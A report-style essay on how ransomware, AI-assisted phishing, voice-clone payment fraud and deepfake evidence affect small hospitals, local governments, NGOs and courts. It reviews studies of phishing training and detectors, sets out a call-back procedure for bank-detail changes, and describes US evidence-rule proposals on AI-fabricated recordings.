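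*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study on another subject, found that English hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017. The attack lasted only days, so it seems unlikely to have changed the index for the whole year by much. Perhaps the hospitals that patched late were also struggling in other ways. If so, comparing them with other hospitals gives better evidence about which hospitals fall behind than about how ransomware affects patients.

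Individual cases show more clearly how an attack harms patients. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and found 132 distinct harms. It also drew on 184 Reddit posts that clinicians had checked for relevance. Some patients were at risk because they needed urgent treatment, such as those with strokes or cardiac arrests. Others depended on digital equipment, including cancer patients who needed radiotherapy machines. The review linked failures of monitoring networks to fetal deaths, and Reddit posts described door-access systems that kept staff from giving life-saving treatment.

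A catalogue like this cannot show how often each harm occurs, because people tend to report striking failures and nobody can verify most anonymous accounts. It is more useful for planning, since a hospital can use it to check whether its own doors, alarms and radiotherapy machines would work without the network.

### The hospital next door

An attack on one hospital sends patients to others that may be little better prepared. While Monadnock was closed to ambulances, Cheshire Medical Center asked crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when that was safe, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). Cheshire had just been closing a unit to save money. When Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts diverted ambulances in April 2026, one nearby hospital brought in extra staff and another activated its plans for a surge of patients, The Boston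 Globe (2026) reported.

Straw and colleagues' review reports that at hospitals near one that had been attacked, survival with a good outcome after cardiac arrest fell from 40% to 4.5%. Such studies involve few patients, and one survivor out of 22 would give 4.5%. A fall is believable, since a crowded emergency department and a longer ambulance journey both delay treatment, but it would be unwise to expect one of that size everywhere.

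Neighbouring institutions can prepare for an attack only if someone tells them about it. Incidents shut down systems at two hospitals in Lewiston, Maine, within weeks of each other. The fire chief in Gardiner, whose ambulances regularly take patients to both, learned of this from a reporter, according to the Sun Journal. There was no routine for the hospitals to alert the chief. Warren County had the same problem internally, between its engineer and its treasurer.

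### Do victims and their neighbours invest afterwards?

Rogers's idea of a cue-to-action predicts that an attack will prompt the victim, and perhaps nearby institutions, to spend on security. Victims do seem to spend. Washburn County bought round-the-clock monitoring of its servers, workstations and firewall from a company that had helped it recover. The Falls City hospital replaced its network. Monadnock's leaders made a weaker commitment, promising further safeguards "as needed".

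It is harder to see how neighbours react to an attack. Rusk County, which borders Washburn, was attacked earlier in 2026, and Iowa County was hit by ransomware the year before. Washburn still chose its high-end monitoring only after its own network went down. An attack on St Paul in the summer of 2025 shut the city's network for weeks and made news across Minnesota, but criminals got into Winona's systems six months later, and again after that. Counties that took a neighbour's attack as a warning and then avoided an attack themselves would not appear in the news, so these cases can't show that such warnings usually fail.

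A town recorder quoted in Tennessee's evidence to Congress saw the value of security in a small town after witnessing ransomware in a previous job. If this is common, staff who change employers may spread awareness and protective measures more effectively than headlines or alerts do.

There is little evidence on whether the spending lasts. The closest long-term study covers data breaches in general, many of them less severe than ransomware. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* reports that death rates among heart-attack patients rose in the months and years after a breach. The researchers attributed this to the security changes hospitals made afterwards, not to the hackers. For example, an extra login step could delay a nurse who urgently needs a record. The result suggests that hospitals make lasting changes, but that hurried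 ones can harm patients.

A proper test would follow victims for several years and record whether each still paid for monitoring and rehearsed its recovery. Once the emergency money runs out, victims face the same budget problems that delayed these measures before the attack. Another attack can come even sooner. Winona was attacked again after 75 days, probably less time than it would take to choose a supplier, sign a contract and install a new system.

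### Where AI is documented and where it is assumed

Many recent accounts link ransomware to AI. In *As AI spreads, Midwest's summer cyberattacks may be just the beginning*, Shea (2026) writes that criminals are using AI to "turbocharge" attacks on cash-strapped communities. John Riggi, writing in Think Global Health, says that criminals and hostile states are starting to use AI to find flaws and develop malicious software quickly. Darby reports rapid growth in AI-enabled attacks. All three describe a general trend and do not tie AI to a particular attack on a county or hospital.

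The clearest documented case is still the 2025 extortion campaign that one criminal ran with Claude. Even that campaign was not strictly ransomware, because the criminal threatened to publish stolen data instead of locking it. Officials who publicly described the attacks on Winona, Washburn, Chelan and Monadnock did not say that the attackers used AI. Olson said that no employee in Washburn clicked on anything, which makes an AI-written phishing email unlikely, but the attackers could still have used AI to find a weakness.

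Atlanta, Baltimore and Curry County all suffered severe ransomware attacks before AI could do much of an attacker's work. The damage ransomware still does can therefore be explained without AI, but AI could explain an increase by making smaller targets profitable.

Investigators could learn more from the time between an intruder's entry and the lockout. Forensic reports often establish it, and it should be shrinking, particularly for small victims, if AI is doing more of the attackers' work. Minnesota already collects incident reports from public bodies, and 269 public entities and government contractors reported possible incidents in 2025. Publishing the times without the victims' names would show counties whether they can still expect to have weeks to notice an intruder, as Curry County did, or only hours.

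## Phishing and voice-clone fraud

A payment fraudster may only have to persuade an employee, whereas a ransomware gang has to get into its victim's computers. In Warren County, for example, the treasurer's office sent the money itself. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* puts the year's reported losses at $3.05 billion from business email compromise and $32 million from ransomware. The ransomware figure usually leaves out lost business and repairs, so the true gap is much smaller. Still, the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise average about $123,000 each, which is more than many local bodies spend on security in a year.

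Employers have long told staff to distrust messages with bad spelling and callers whose voices they don't recognize. Both clues were incidental to the fraud. Many criminals made mistakes because they were writing in a second language, and their voices were unfamiliar because they didn't know the people they called. AI corrects the language and can imitate a familiar voice. The old advice may now do harm, because an employee who has learned that fraud looks careless could take a well-written message as genuine.

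### Phishing without the mistakes

AI models from 2024 could already write phishing emails that worked as well as those written by people. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports an experiment with 101 people in which 54% clicked on links in emails that AI had produced without human help. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% in the control group. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails among about 9,000 university employees and also found that AI could do as well as people.

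In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to all 7,741 staff of a German university. For some of the staff, software searched the web for the person's email address and used AI to write a message based on what it found. For comparison, a researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, taking up to seven minutes on each.

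| Type of email | Delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | about 10% |
| Personal, written by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

The researcher did best but needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails, or about seven minutes each. The AI messages cost about three cents each. Murphy and Stone describe this change in attack costs. Before it, a criminal would not have spent seven minutes on a town clerk who might have nothing worth stealing.

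Personalising phishing emails raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 among staff who had some information about them online. Czybik and colleagues conclude that it nearly tripled the rate, but their comparison exaggerates the effect because everyone who received a personalised email had such information online, while most people who received a generic one had none. The lower estimate uses as its baseline the roughly 600 staff who had such information but received a generic email. About 7% of them clicked if AI had written the email and 5% if a person had.

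Other features of the study probably made the emails less effective than a criminal's would be. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and it trains them regularly. The researchers also used small models that run on a single computer and are much less capable than the best commercial ones.

An institution can't rely on its spam filter to stop such messages. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged one. AI can detect phishing better, at least in a laboratory. In the experiment with 101 people, the researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort 381 emails. It classified 97% of them correctly and rejected no genuine ones. A small office, however, gets whatever filter its email provider supplies.

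Unexpectedly, the staff with the most information online were the least likely to click on a personalized phishing email written by AI (6.3%, against more than 12% for the others). The models tended to stray from the facts when they had many to choose from. Better models may not, but for now it isn't obvious that a town, which generally must publish its officials' names and duties, makes phishing easier by publishing more.

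In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. When the model was given only the workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. When it was also given their name, title, duties, a co-worker and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. Participants were answering a survey and knew the emails were fake, so the results show which messages seem more convincing, not how many people would click at work.

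Participants' explanations are more useful. Nearly all who mentioned how the message arrived said this made it suspicious, for example because a real request would have come through an internal system instead of an emailed link. Asking "Would this normally reach me this way?" is therefore better than checking the spelling. That question would not have protected Warren County, because its own staff sent the caller to the county's usual form.

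Among people who didn't intend to click, more personal messages also made deleting the email more likely and reporting it less likely. In a small office with no monitoring, an employee's report may be the only warning colleagues get.

### Voices that pass for the real person

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and played recordings to 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard two clips at a time and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, they said yes about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time.

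The other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That is a little better than chance, but too inaccurate for screening phone calls. Suppose that one in every 1,000 calls to a finance office uses a clone, and that staff do as well as these listeners. They would have a 61% chance of catching the clone, but would also wrongly suspect about 326 genuine callers. With so many false alarms, staff would soon stop acting on their suspicions.

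The listeners had never met the speakers, so a treasurer might do better at judging the voice of a manager she speaks to every day. The clips also averaged only about five seconds, and listeners judged longer ones more accurately. However, the people judging single clips knew that some were fake, and an employee taking a routine call has no such warning.

For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) made clones from about four minutes of each person's speech. Fifty listeners compared 40 clones with 40 human voices, and the clones could sound as real as the humans, but not more so. Listeners also rated the AI voices as more dominant, which matters for fraud because a criminal posing as a manager wants the clerk to obey. The researchers ran these tests in October 2024, and cloning is unlikely to have become worse since then.

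### Eight months at UC San Diego Health

Perhaps training can teach employees to spot subtler clues when they can't rely on obvious ones. The most informative test so far is an experiment at a Californian health system, which covered more than 19,500 employees over eight months of 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results. Each month the health system sent every employee a simulated phishing email, and it used ten different emails over the course of the experiment.

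The health system randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked on the link saw a lesson about phishing. The lesson was either a page to read or a set of interactive questions, and either general or about the email the person had just fallen for. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page. This comparison group makes the trial valuable because some emails are much harder to resist than others. Without it, a company that happened to send less convincing emails later in the year would conclude that its training had worked.

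Employees in the training groups clicked less often, by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. Ho and colleagues estimate a relative reduction of 9.5%, using a statistical model that adjusts for the emails each person received. UC San Diego's summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, gives the difference as 2%, which a reader could easily mistake for a relative reduction.

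The choice of email mattered far more than the training, as four of the ten show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training helped most with the email that fooled the fewest people and made no measurable difference with the one that fooled the most. The emails were a vendor's standard templates, which makes the result more worrying now that AI helps criminals write messages like the one that fooled the most people.

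The lessons did so little because most people barely looked at them. Depending on the type of lesson, employees closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases. In more than three quarters of cases they spent less than a minute on it, and they completed only 24% of the lessons. The design also misses most of the staff, since only those who click are taught, typically about 10% in a given month. The others were still vulnerable, as 56% of employees had clicked at least once by the end, and hundreds who had resisted seven emails fell for the eighth.

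Completing a lesson was associated with less clicking only when the lesson was interactive. Employees who had finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who had received one but not finished it. For lessons that were pages of text, each additional one completed was associated with an 18.5% higher chance of clicking. Employees chose whether to finish, so these figures may partly reflect existing differences between them. A conscientious employee is more likely to complete a quiz and perhaps also to examine an email. Also, only someone who keeps clicking can complete several lessons.

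Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, similarly found that staff who engaged with the lesson after a click were more likely to keep clicking than those who dismissed it. One possible reason is that a test with no consequences teaches people that clicking is harmless.

The health system also required every employee to take a general security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken it and whether they clicked. This suggests that either the course's benefit lasted all year or the course had little benefit. Because the course was mandatory, the trial can't show what would happen without it.

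### What a small office can learn from a large hospital

UC San Diego Health has far more security resources than a typical town hall, including a security chief, a security team and a contract with a training company. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the health system receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Its results may not carry over to a four-person office.

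The other large trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), was also in a big organisation. A company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. According to Ho and colleagues, employees in this trial who received training clicked more often than those who did not. Because the two trials were in different industries, the disappointing result is less likely to be peculiar to hospitals, but neither trial provides evidence about small organisations.

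A small reduction in clicking could help a small office more than a large organisation. If a phishing email reaches all ten employees in an office, and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks falls to 58%. In an organisation of 1,000 people, somebody is practically certain to click either way.

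That advantage may disappear if small offices start from a higher click rate. Czybik and colleagues describe a study by Weinz and others in which organisations of different sizes were sent AI-written emails. Click rates in the study exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

A small office could also teach its staff in person. Ho and colleagues can't rule out that live instruction, with someone answering each employee's questions, would work much better, but they doubt that a large employer could afford it. In a four-person office, one conversation would reach the entire staff, though none of these trials tested that approach.

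The trials also measured clicks on links, but the most expensive frauds often don't involve a link. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* had planned to simulate a fraud by a criminal posing as the chief executive, but cancelled that email because it caused too much confusion. Employers understandably avoid such tests, so the evidence on training mostly concerns stolen passwords and harmful files, and there is little evidence on whether a trained clerk would refuse to change a supplier's bank details.

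### The case for training

Many earlier studies found that training works. Volunteers in laboratories become better at telling phishing from genuine email and remember what they learned for at least several days. Ho and colleagues think the difference is mainly attention, since volunteers in one such study spent 15 minutes on the material. Training may therefore work for people who actually do it, which is a reason to give staff paid time for it rather than just sending them a web page.

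Some workplace evidence also favours training. An analysis of eight months of simulated phishing at a company with 19,000 employees concluded that training helped people to recognise persuasive emails. A study of 7,089 South Korean organisations found fewer security incidents at those that spent more time on training. Neither study assigned training at random, so these results deserve less weight than the trials. The organisations that trained more may also have had better filters and more staff.

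A later trial by the *Phishing in Organizations* team did find a small benefit from training. But employees who received only an email warning of consequences for failing the next test improved just as much. If such an email works as well as training, a small office can avoid paying for the training.

Training may also make employees more likely to report phishing emails, which click rates don't measure. If one employee reports an email within minutes, an administrator can remove it from everyone else's inbox. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. Somebody must also receive the reports, and in many small institutions that person is an outside contractor who visits once a week.

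In an article from the University of Chicago, where he teaches, Ho says that insurers and regulators commonly require institutions to hold annual courses, and that these requirements probably don't provide good value in their current form. A county that pays for a course to satisfy its insurer may believe it has dealt with phishing. Ho and colleagues recommend spending on technical protection instead, such as physical login keys and password managers that won't fill in a password on the wrong website. Those measures protect accounts, but they don't stop an employee from paying a false invoice.

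### One per cent of the losses

Complaints to the FBI suggest that AI has had little effect on payment fraud so far. The FBI received about a million complaints of all kinds in 2025, of which 22,364 were labeled "AI related". Those complaints involved losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. The share was lower for business email compromise, where about $30 million of the $3.05 billion lost, or 1%, reportedly involved AI.

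The simplest reading is that AI still plays a marginal role in this kind of fraud. Business email compromise was a large crime before anyone could clone a voice cheaply, and it takes little eloquence. An email with a new account number can be three sentences long, and the caller who got $3.3 million from Warren County was hard to understand. The harder parts are finding out which invoice is due, getting the timing right and moving the money before anyone notices.

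But victims may have no way of knowing whether AI was used. An email doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it, and a finance office that has lost money learns only that the account it paid belonged to somebody else. Like the survey figures on attacks, the FBI's share includes only what victims notice. The FBI would record 1% if AI played a part in 1% of the losses and victims always recognised it, or if AI played a part in 20% and victims recognised it in one case out of 20.

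The difference between 4% overall and 1% for business email compromise could arise because victims notice AI more easily in other frauds, for example when an investment scheme uses a fake video of a celebrity. It could also arise because AI is more useful in those frauds. The difference alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The figure is better treated as a rough minimum than as an estimate. Even as a minimum it could be too high, since a few victims may blame AI for a deception that a human carried out, perhaps because that is less embarrassing. The experiments suggest that victims can't recognise most of the AI they meet, but they don't show how often criminals use it. Seized computers or AI companies' records of misuse would provide better evidence than asking more victims.

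### How a town can stop a false change of bank details

Suppose a small town owes a paving company $90,000. The clerk receives an email, in the company's usual style, saying that the company has changed banks. An hour later, a caller using a clone of the company bookkeeper's voice checks that the new details have arrived. The clerk has spoken to the bookkeeper several times and recognises the voice.

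The office can protect itself with a fixed procedure:

1. The clerk changes nothing during the call and says that the office always rings back.
2. The clerk takes the company's number from the signed contract or the supplier file. The number in the email, on a request form or on the telephone's display won't do.
3. The clerk rings that number, asks the company to confirm the change, and notes who answered and when.
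4. A second person, who did not handle the request, reads the note and only then releases the payment.

When the clerk rings, the real bookkeeper answers and says that the company has not changed banks.

A little notation makes the contrast clear. Let v be the chance that the voice convinces the clerk. If the clerk rings back only when a caller seems suspicious, the fraud succeeds with probability v, which rises as clones improve. If the rule covers every change, the fraud succeeds only when the clerk skips the call, with probability s, and the second person fails to notice, with probability a:

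chance of success = s × a

If the clerk skips one call in ten and the second person misses one omission in five, the chance of both happening is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, regardless of the quality of the voice.

However, s may still rise with v, because a caller with a commanding voice who claims to be the mayor and demands payment within the hour makes the clerk more likely to skip the call. The rule therefore has to apply to everyone, including the person who wrote it, and the clerk must not have the power to waive it.

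A second approver helps only by checking something the first might have missed. One who checks the amount and sees that the town does owe $90,000 will approve the payment, because everything except the account number is correct. The bank's calls to Warren County, as Norton describes them, had the same weakness. Whoever reviews the payment has to ask whether anyone confirmed the new account with the supplier.

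Criminals can get around the procedure of confirming new bank details by phone. They might first ask the town to update the paving company's telephone number, wait a month, and then send the new bank details. The office should treat a change of telephone number like a change of bank account and confirm it on the old number. It should also keep a copy of its contact list where an intruder in the email system can't edit it. Bank transfers accounted for 86% of losses to business email compromise, and the FBI has a team that tries to recover transfers when victims report them quickly.

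### Why small offices skip the call

The procedure is cheap. Suppose the town has 300 suppliers, and a tenth of them change banks each year. Thirty ten-minute calls, at $40 an hour, would cost $200 a year. The average reported loss is $123,000, so the calls are worth making if they prevent one such fraud every 600 years.

The second approver is harder to arrange because, as Nather pointed out, the smallest organisations can't divide duties among different people. Many banks let a customer require two people to approve a transfer online, so an elected treasurer or a board member could approve it from home. But these people have jobs and take holidays, and an organisation won't keep the rule if their absences delay the payroll every August.

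Calls to suppliers also go unanswered. A supplier with one bookkeeper may take three days to respond, and by then the invoice is overdue and the supplier is complaining. Many offices have no reliable number on file because they have always taken it from the signature in the latest email.

The calls also rarely have visible results and can seem to accuse a supplier or the mayor of dishonesty. One letter telling all suppliers that the office will phone about every change removes most of the embarrassment. The mayor can reassure staff by promising in writing that nobody will get into trouble for delaying a payment to check it.

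None of the survey results described earlier shows how many institutions make call-back checks or require a second approver, so Warren County may be typical or unusually careless. The British survey's main measures, such as multi-factor authentication and training, protect computers more than payments. Asking a random sample of finance offices what they did the last time a supplier changed banks would show how common these checks are better than asking whether they have a policy, which they may not follow.

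### NGOs and their donors

NGOs face the same payment fraud, and the way they are funded can make security harder to pay for. Donors often fund particular projects and limit how much of a grant can go to overheads. A charity can therefore have a million dollars for vaccines and almost nothing to pay someone to look after its computers. It has to cover security, rent and accounting from the small amount of money that comes without conditions.

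Distance between colleagues makes deception easier. A finance officer in one country may send money to a field office in another on the instructions of a director she has met twice. After an earthquake, urgent requests from new partners and unfamiliar banks are normal. An employee at a town hall can walk down the corridor to ask whether a message is real, but at an international organization the call-back check may have to wait until someone in a distant time zone wakes up. Agreeing on call-back numbers and a deputy for each approver before an emergency takes little effort and would remove much of the delay.

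Dependence on donors can also discourage NGOs from reporting fraud. An NGO that admits it was tricked into sending grant money to a criminal may fear losing its next grant. If it keeps quiet, other NGOs with the same donors don't hear about the fraud. A funder could reduce this fear by promising not to punish NGOs that report promptly.

*Nonprofit Cybersecurity Incident Report* (Eshleman, 2026) counts incidents among the clients of Community IT, an American company that provides IT support to nonprofits. The clients typically have 15 to 300 staff. Cases of wire fraud among them fell from three in 2024 to one in 2025. Eshleman, the company's chief technology officer, suggests that training and stronger financial controls are responsible.

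The risk may have fallen in the second year, but four cases are too few to show it. Even if the risk had been the same in both years, there would be about a 31% chance that at most one of the four cases occurred in the second. The company also sells the kind of help that its report recommends. Its figures would leave out a volunteer-run charity with no IT budget, and nonprofits that pay for professional support are probably better protected than those that can't afford it.

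According to Eshleman, wire fraud against these nonprofits always involved a compromised internal account. The criminal was writing from a colleague's real address and could presumably read the earlier correspondence. Checking the spelling or the sender's address would not have exposed such a message, and a reply asking whether it was genuine would have gone to the criminal. Telephoning the colleague would still have exposed the fraud.

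Incidents involving viruses and other malicious software rose from 13 to 57. Eshleman considers AI a factor because it helps criminals produce new variants and because staff run their own AI-generated tools and scripts. This is his interpretation, and better monitoring could explain some of the rise.

NGOs also face attackers who aren't after money. Eshleman counted six attacks by state-backed groups in 2025, up from three the year before, and reports more personal attacks on nonprofit staff, including the publication of their home addresses. He stresses that most attacks on nonprofits are still financial. But a human rights group may hold the names of witnesses a government wants to find, and requiring a second person to approve payments won't stop an intruder from stealing that list. The group needs to protect its accounts, including the personal ones staff use for work, and delete names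 it no longer needs.

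## Fabricated evidence in courts and small newsrooms

Judges and editors often can't verify a doubtful recording by asking the person in it, because that person may have a reason to lie. An official who appears on video taking a bribe will probably call the video fake whether it is or not. This often makes a recording harder to check than a suspicious phone call, where a clerk can hang up and call the real person.

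Courts and newsrooms have to decide whether recordings, images and documents from outsiders are real. They may have little time to do so, because a hearing is that afternoon or a rival is about to publish, and small courts and newsrooms have no forensic expert to ask. Secure networks help keep ransomware out of a court, but they don't stop fabricated material that a litigant or reader submits openly.

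### Two ways to be wrong

Accepting fabricated evidence can seriously harm an innocent person. U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes an informant who gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to an innocent person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The details came out in January 2026, when a judge in Texas sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that AI produced the material.

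Rejecting genuine evidence can be just as harmful. In February 2026, New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that a family court should not have accepted videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority noted that a person who had held the videos was technically skilled. It gave no weight to the furniture matching the real home, because forgers usually start from real footage. The ruling prevented a terrible injustice if the videos were fake, but threw out evidence that a child needed protection if they were genuine.

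One of the dissenting judges warned that a litigant could now simply suggest that a video was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person or event, and leave the other side to disprove it. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit to such a litigant the "liar's dividend". As people learn how easily AI can fake a recording, they become more willing to believe someone who denies a real one. Erica Yew, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, says both problems are now reaching American courtrooms.

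Raising awareness of fabricated evidence is riskier than raising awareness of ransomware, because a warning that any recording may be fake gives guilty people an excuse to dismiss real ones. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the excuse on more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly not when it was a video. The experiments predate convincing AI video, so video may offer less protection against such denials now.

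### What a detector's alarm is worth

An office without an expert may turn to software that claims to detect AI-made material, but when fakes are rare, most of the items it flags can be genuine. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 items, 20 of them fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes but also flags 10% of genuine items. It would flag 18 fakes and 98 genuine items, so only about 16% of the flagged items would be fake. An editor who rejected everything flagged would lose all 98 genuine items.

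In general, if b is the share of items that are fake, c the share of fakes the detector catches and f the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged items that are fake = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

The result depends heavily on b, as a few invented cases show.

| Fakes among the items checked | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Chance that a flagged item is fake | Chance that an unflagged item is fake |
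|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 2% | 60% | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |

The same detector is far more useful on items someone already has reason to doubt. An editor should therefore first ask where a video came from, and run the software only if the answer is unsatisfactory. Running a second detector helps less than expected, because two products trained on similar material tend to make the same mistakes.

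Real detectors may perform more like the weaker one in the table. CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI's risks, calls detection "brittle" in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*. Detectors do well on clean test data, but they fail on real-world fakes and often need recalibrating when new AI tools come out. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) measured the drop in performance using video, audio and images that circulated in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

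Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson of OpenAI told a panel of federal rule-makers in Boston on 15 October 2026 that she did not believe a scientific method of detecting AI images would exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both work on the main alternative to detection, labelling AI-made material or recording a file's origin, so they know the subject well but also have an interest in it. Anderson conceded that labelling will never be completely reliable either. Each company uses its own watermarks, or hidden marks in the file, so the absence of one company's mark proves very little.

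### How a court authenticates a recording

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states use as a model for their own rules, a party offering a recording has to produce only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from someone who was in the room, or who recognises the voice, is usually enough, and the court doesn't normally run the recording through an AI detector. The other side can then challenge the recording before the jury decides whether to believe it.

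This low standard made sense when faking a recording took skill and equipment. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in Virginia, the defendant said a recording of a phone call was a deepfake. The federal court held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. Daniel Capra, a law professor who advises the federal rule-makers, objects that deepfakes can fool such witnesses. The voice-clone experiments partly support him, but their listeners had never met the speakers.

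### Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield

The best-documented deepfake in an American court was poorly made. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who represented themselves in a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, asked the court to decide the case in their favour without a trial. They supported the request with video statements from witnesses. Two of the videos purported to show Geri Haas, who also appeared in a third video that looked real.

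Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious because the woman in the two videos had almost no facial expression and the footage looped, according to EDRM. At a hearing on 12 June 2025, Maridol Mendones said some of the witnesses had died or she could not reach them. The judge then ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves.

Metadata, the information a device stores in a file about how it was made, also counted against them. It listed the camera as an iPhone 6 Plus, according to *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). The judge pointed out that Apple's AI features require a much newer phone, so those features could not explain the video's oddities. In another exhibit, a man in colour stood in front of a black-and-white background from a doorbell camera.

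The judge dismissed the case in September 2025 and refused in November to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. The plaintiffs had no lawyers, as Legal Futures confirms in *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, although TechSpot blames lawyers for the video. The difference matters because lawyers who offer false evidence risk losing their licence to practise, a risk that litigants without lawyers don't face.

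Kolakowski exposed the fakes by comparing the videos with a genuine one, reading the metadata and asking about the witnesses, all of which any judge could do. She remained suspicious of the plaintiffs' other evidence but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether it was authentic. Capra calls the videos some of the worst deepfakes ever. Kolakowski's methods would have been less likely to catch a forger who used a better model, gave the witness a plausible expression and removed the metadata.

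### Two federal rules on hold

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has worked on two proposals that people often confuse. One of them, Rule 707, covers material that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's opinion on whether two works of art are similar. It would hold that output to the standards for expert witnesses even if no expert testifies. It would not cover a fake that someone presents as real.

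The other proposal, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes in two steps:

1. A party who says that AI fabricated an item must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it did.
2. If the party does so, the court admits the item only if the side offering it shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

The first step prevents a litigant from challenging evidence merely by calling it a deepfake, which limits the liar's dividend. It also filters the evidence, much as an editor does by asking where a video came from, so the items that reach the second step are more likely to be fake than the average item. The second step raises the standard for those items alone. A witness who recognises the voice would not ordinarily be enough to meet it. The party raising the challenge would also have to give notice before trial, so the other side has time to respond.

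Neither rule is in force. The committee agreed to draft both in November 2024 (Law360, *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, 2024). In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). A year later the committee revised Rule 707 but held it back for more study. It also concluded that a deepfake rule was not warranted "at least for now", according to its chair (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). The October panel in Boston was part of the study of Rule 707. Officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

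### Do the existing rules suffice?

The main reason for waiting is that judges have seen few cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges in January 2026, and 931 (45%) responded. Only 15 said a litigant had ever challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake, and 10 of those had seen it once in the previous two years.

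Even 15 cases may be an overcount. The researchers could trace four of them, and one was a dispute about a zoomed-in clip from a genuine video.

Courts can also reject a baseless claim without a new rule. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa appeals court upheld the use of a video in a sexual abuse trial because the defendant had no evidence for his theory that it was a deepfake. Dismissing the Mendones' whole case may also deter other forgers. The American Bar Association similarly argues that Rule 707 is redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

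Capra replies that the difficulty arises when a challenger does have good evidence of forgery. Under the present standard, a recording could still go to the jury if one witness recognised the voice, however strong that evidence was. Courts also disagree about weak claims. New York's majority worried about deepfakes without direct evidence of one, while Iowa's judges demanded such evidence. In *United States v. Martinez*, a federal court in California told a defendant that he could put his unsupported claims of fabrication to the jury. The first step of Rule 901(c) is meant to prevent this.

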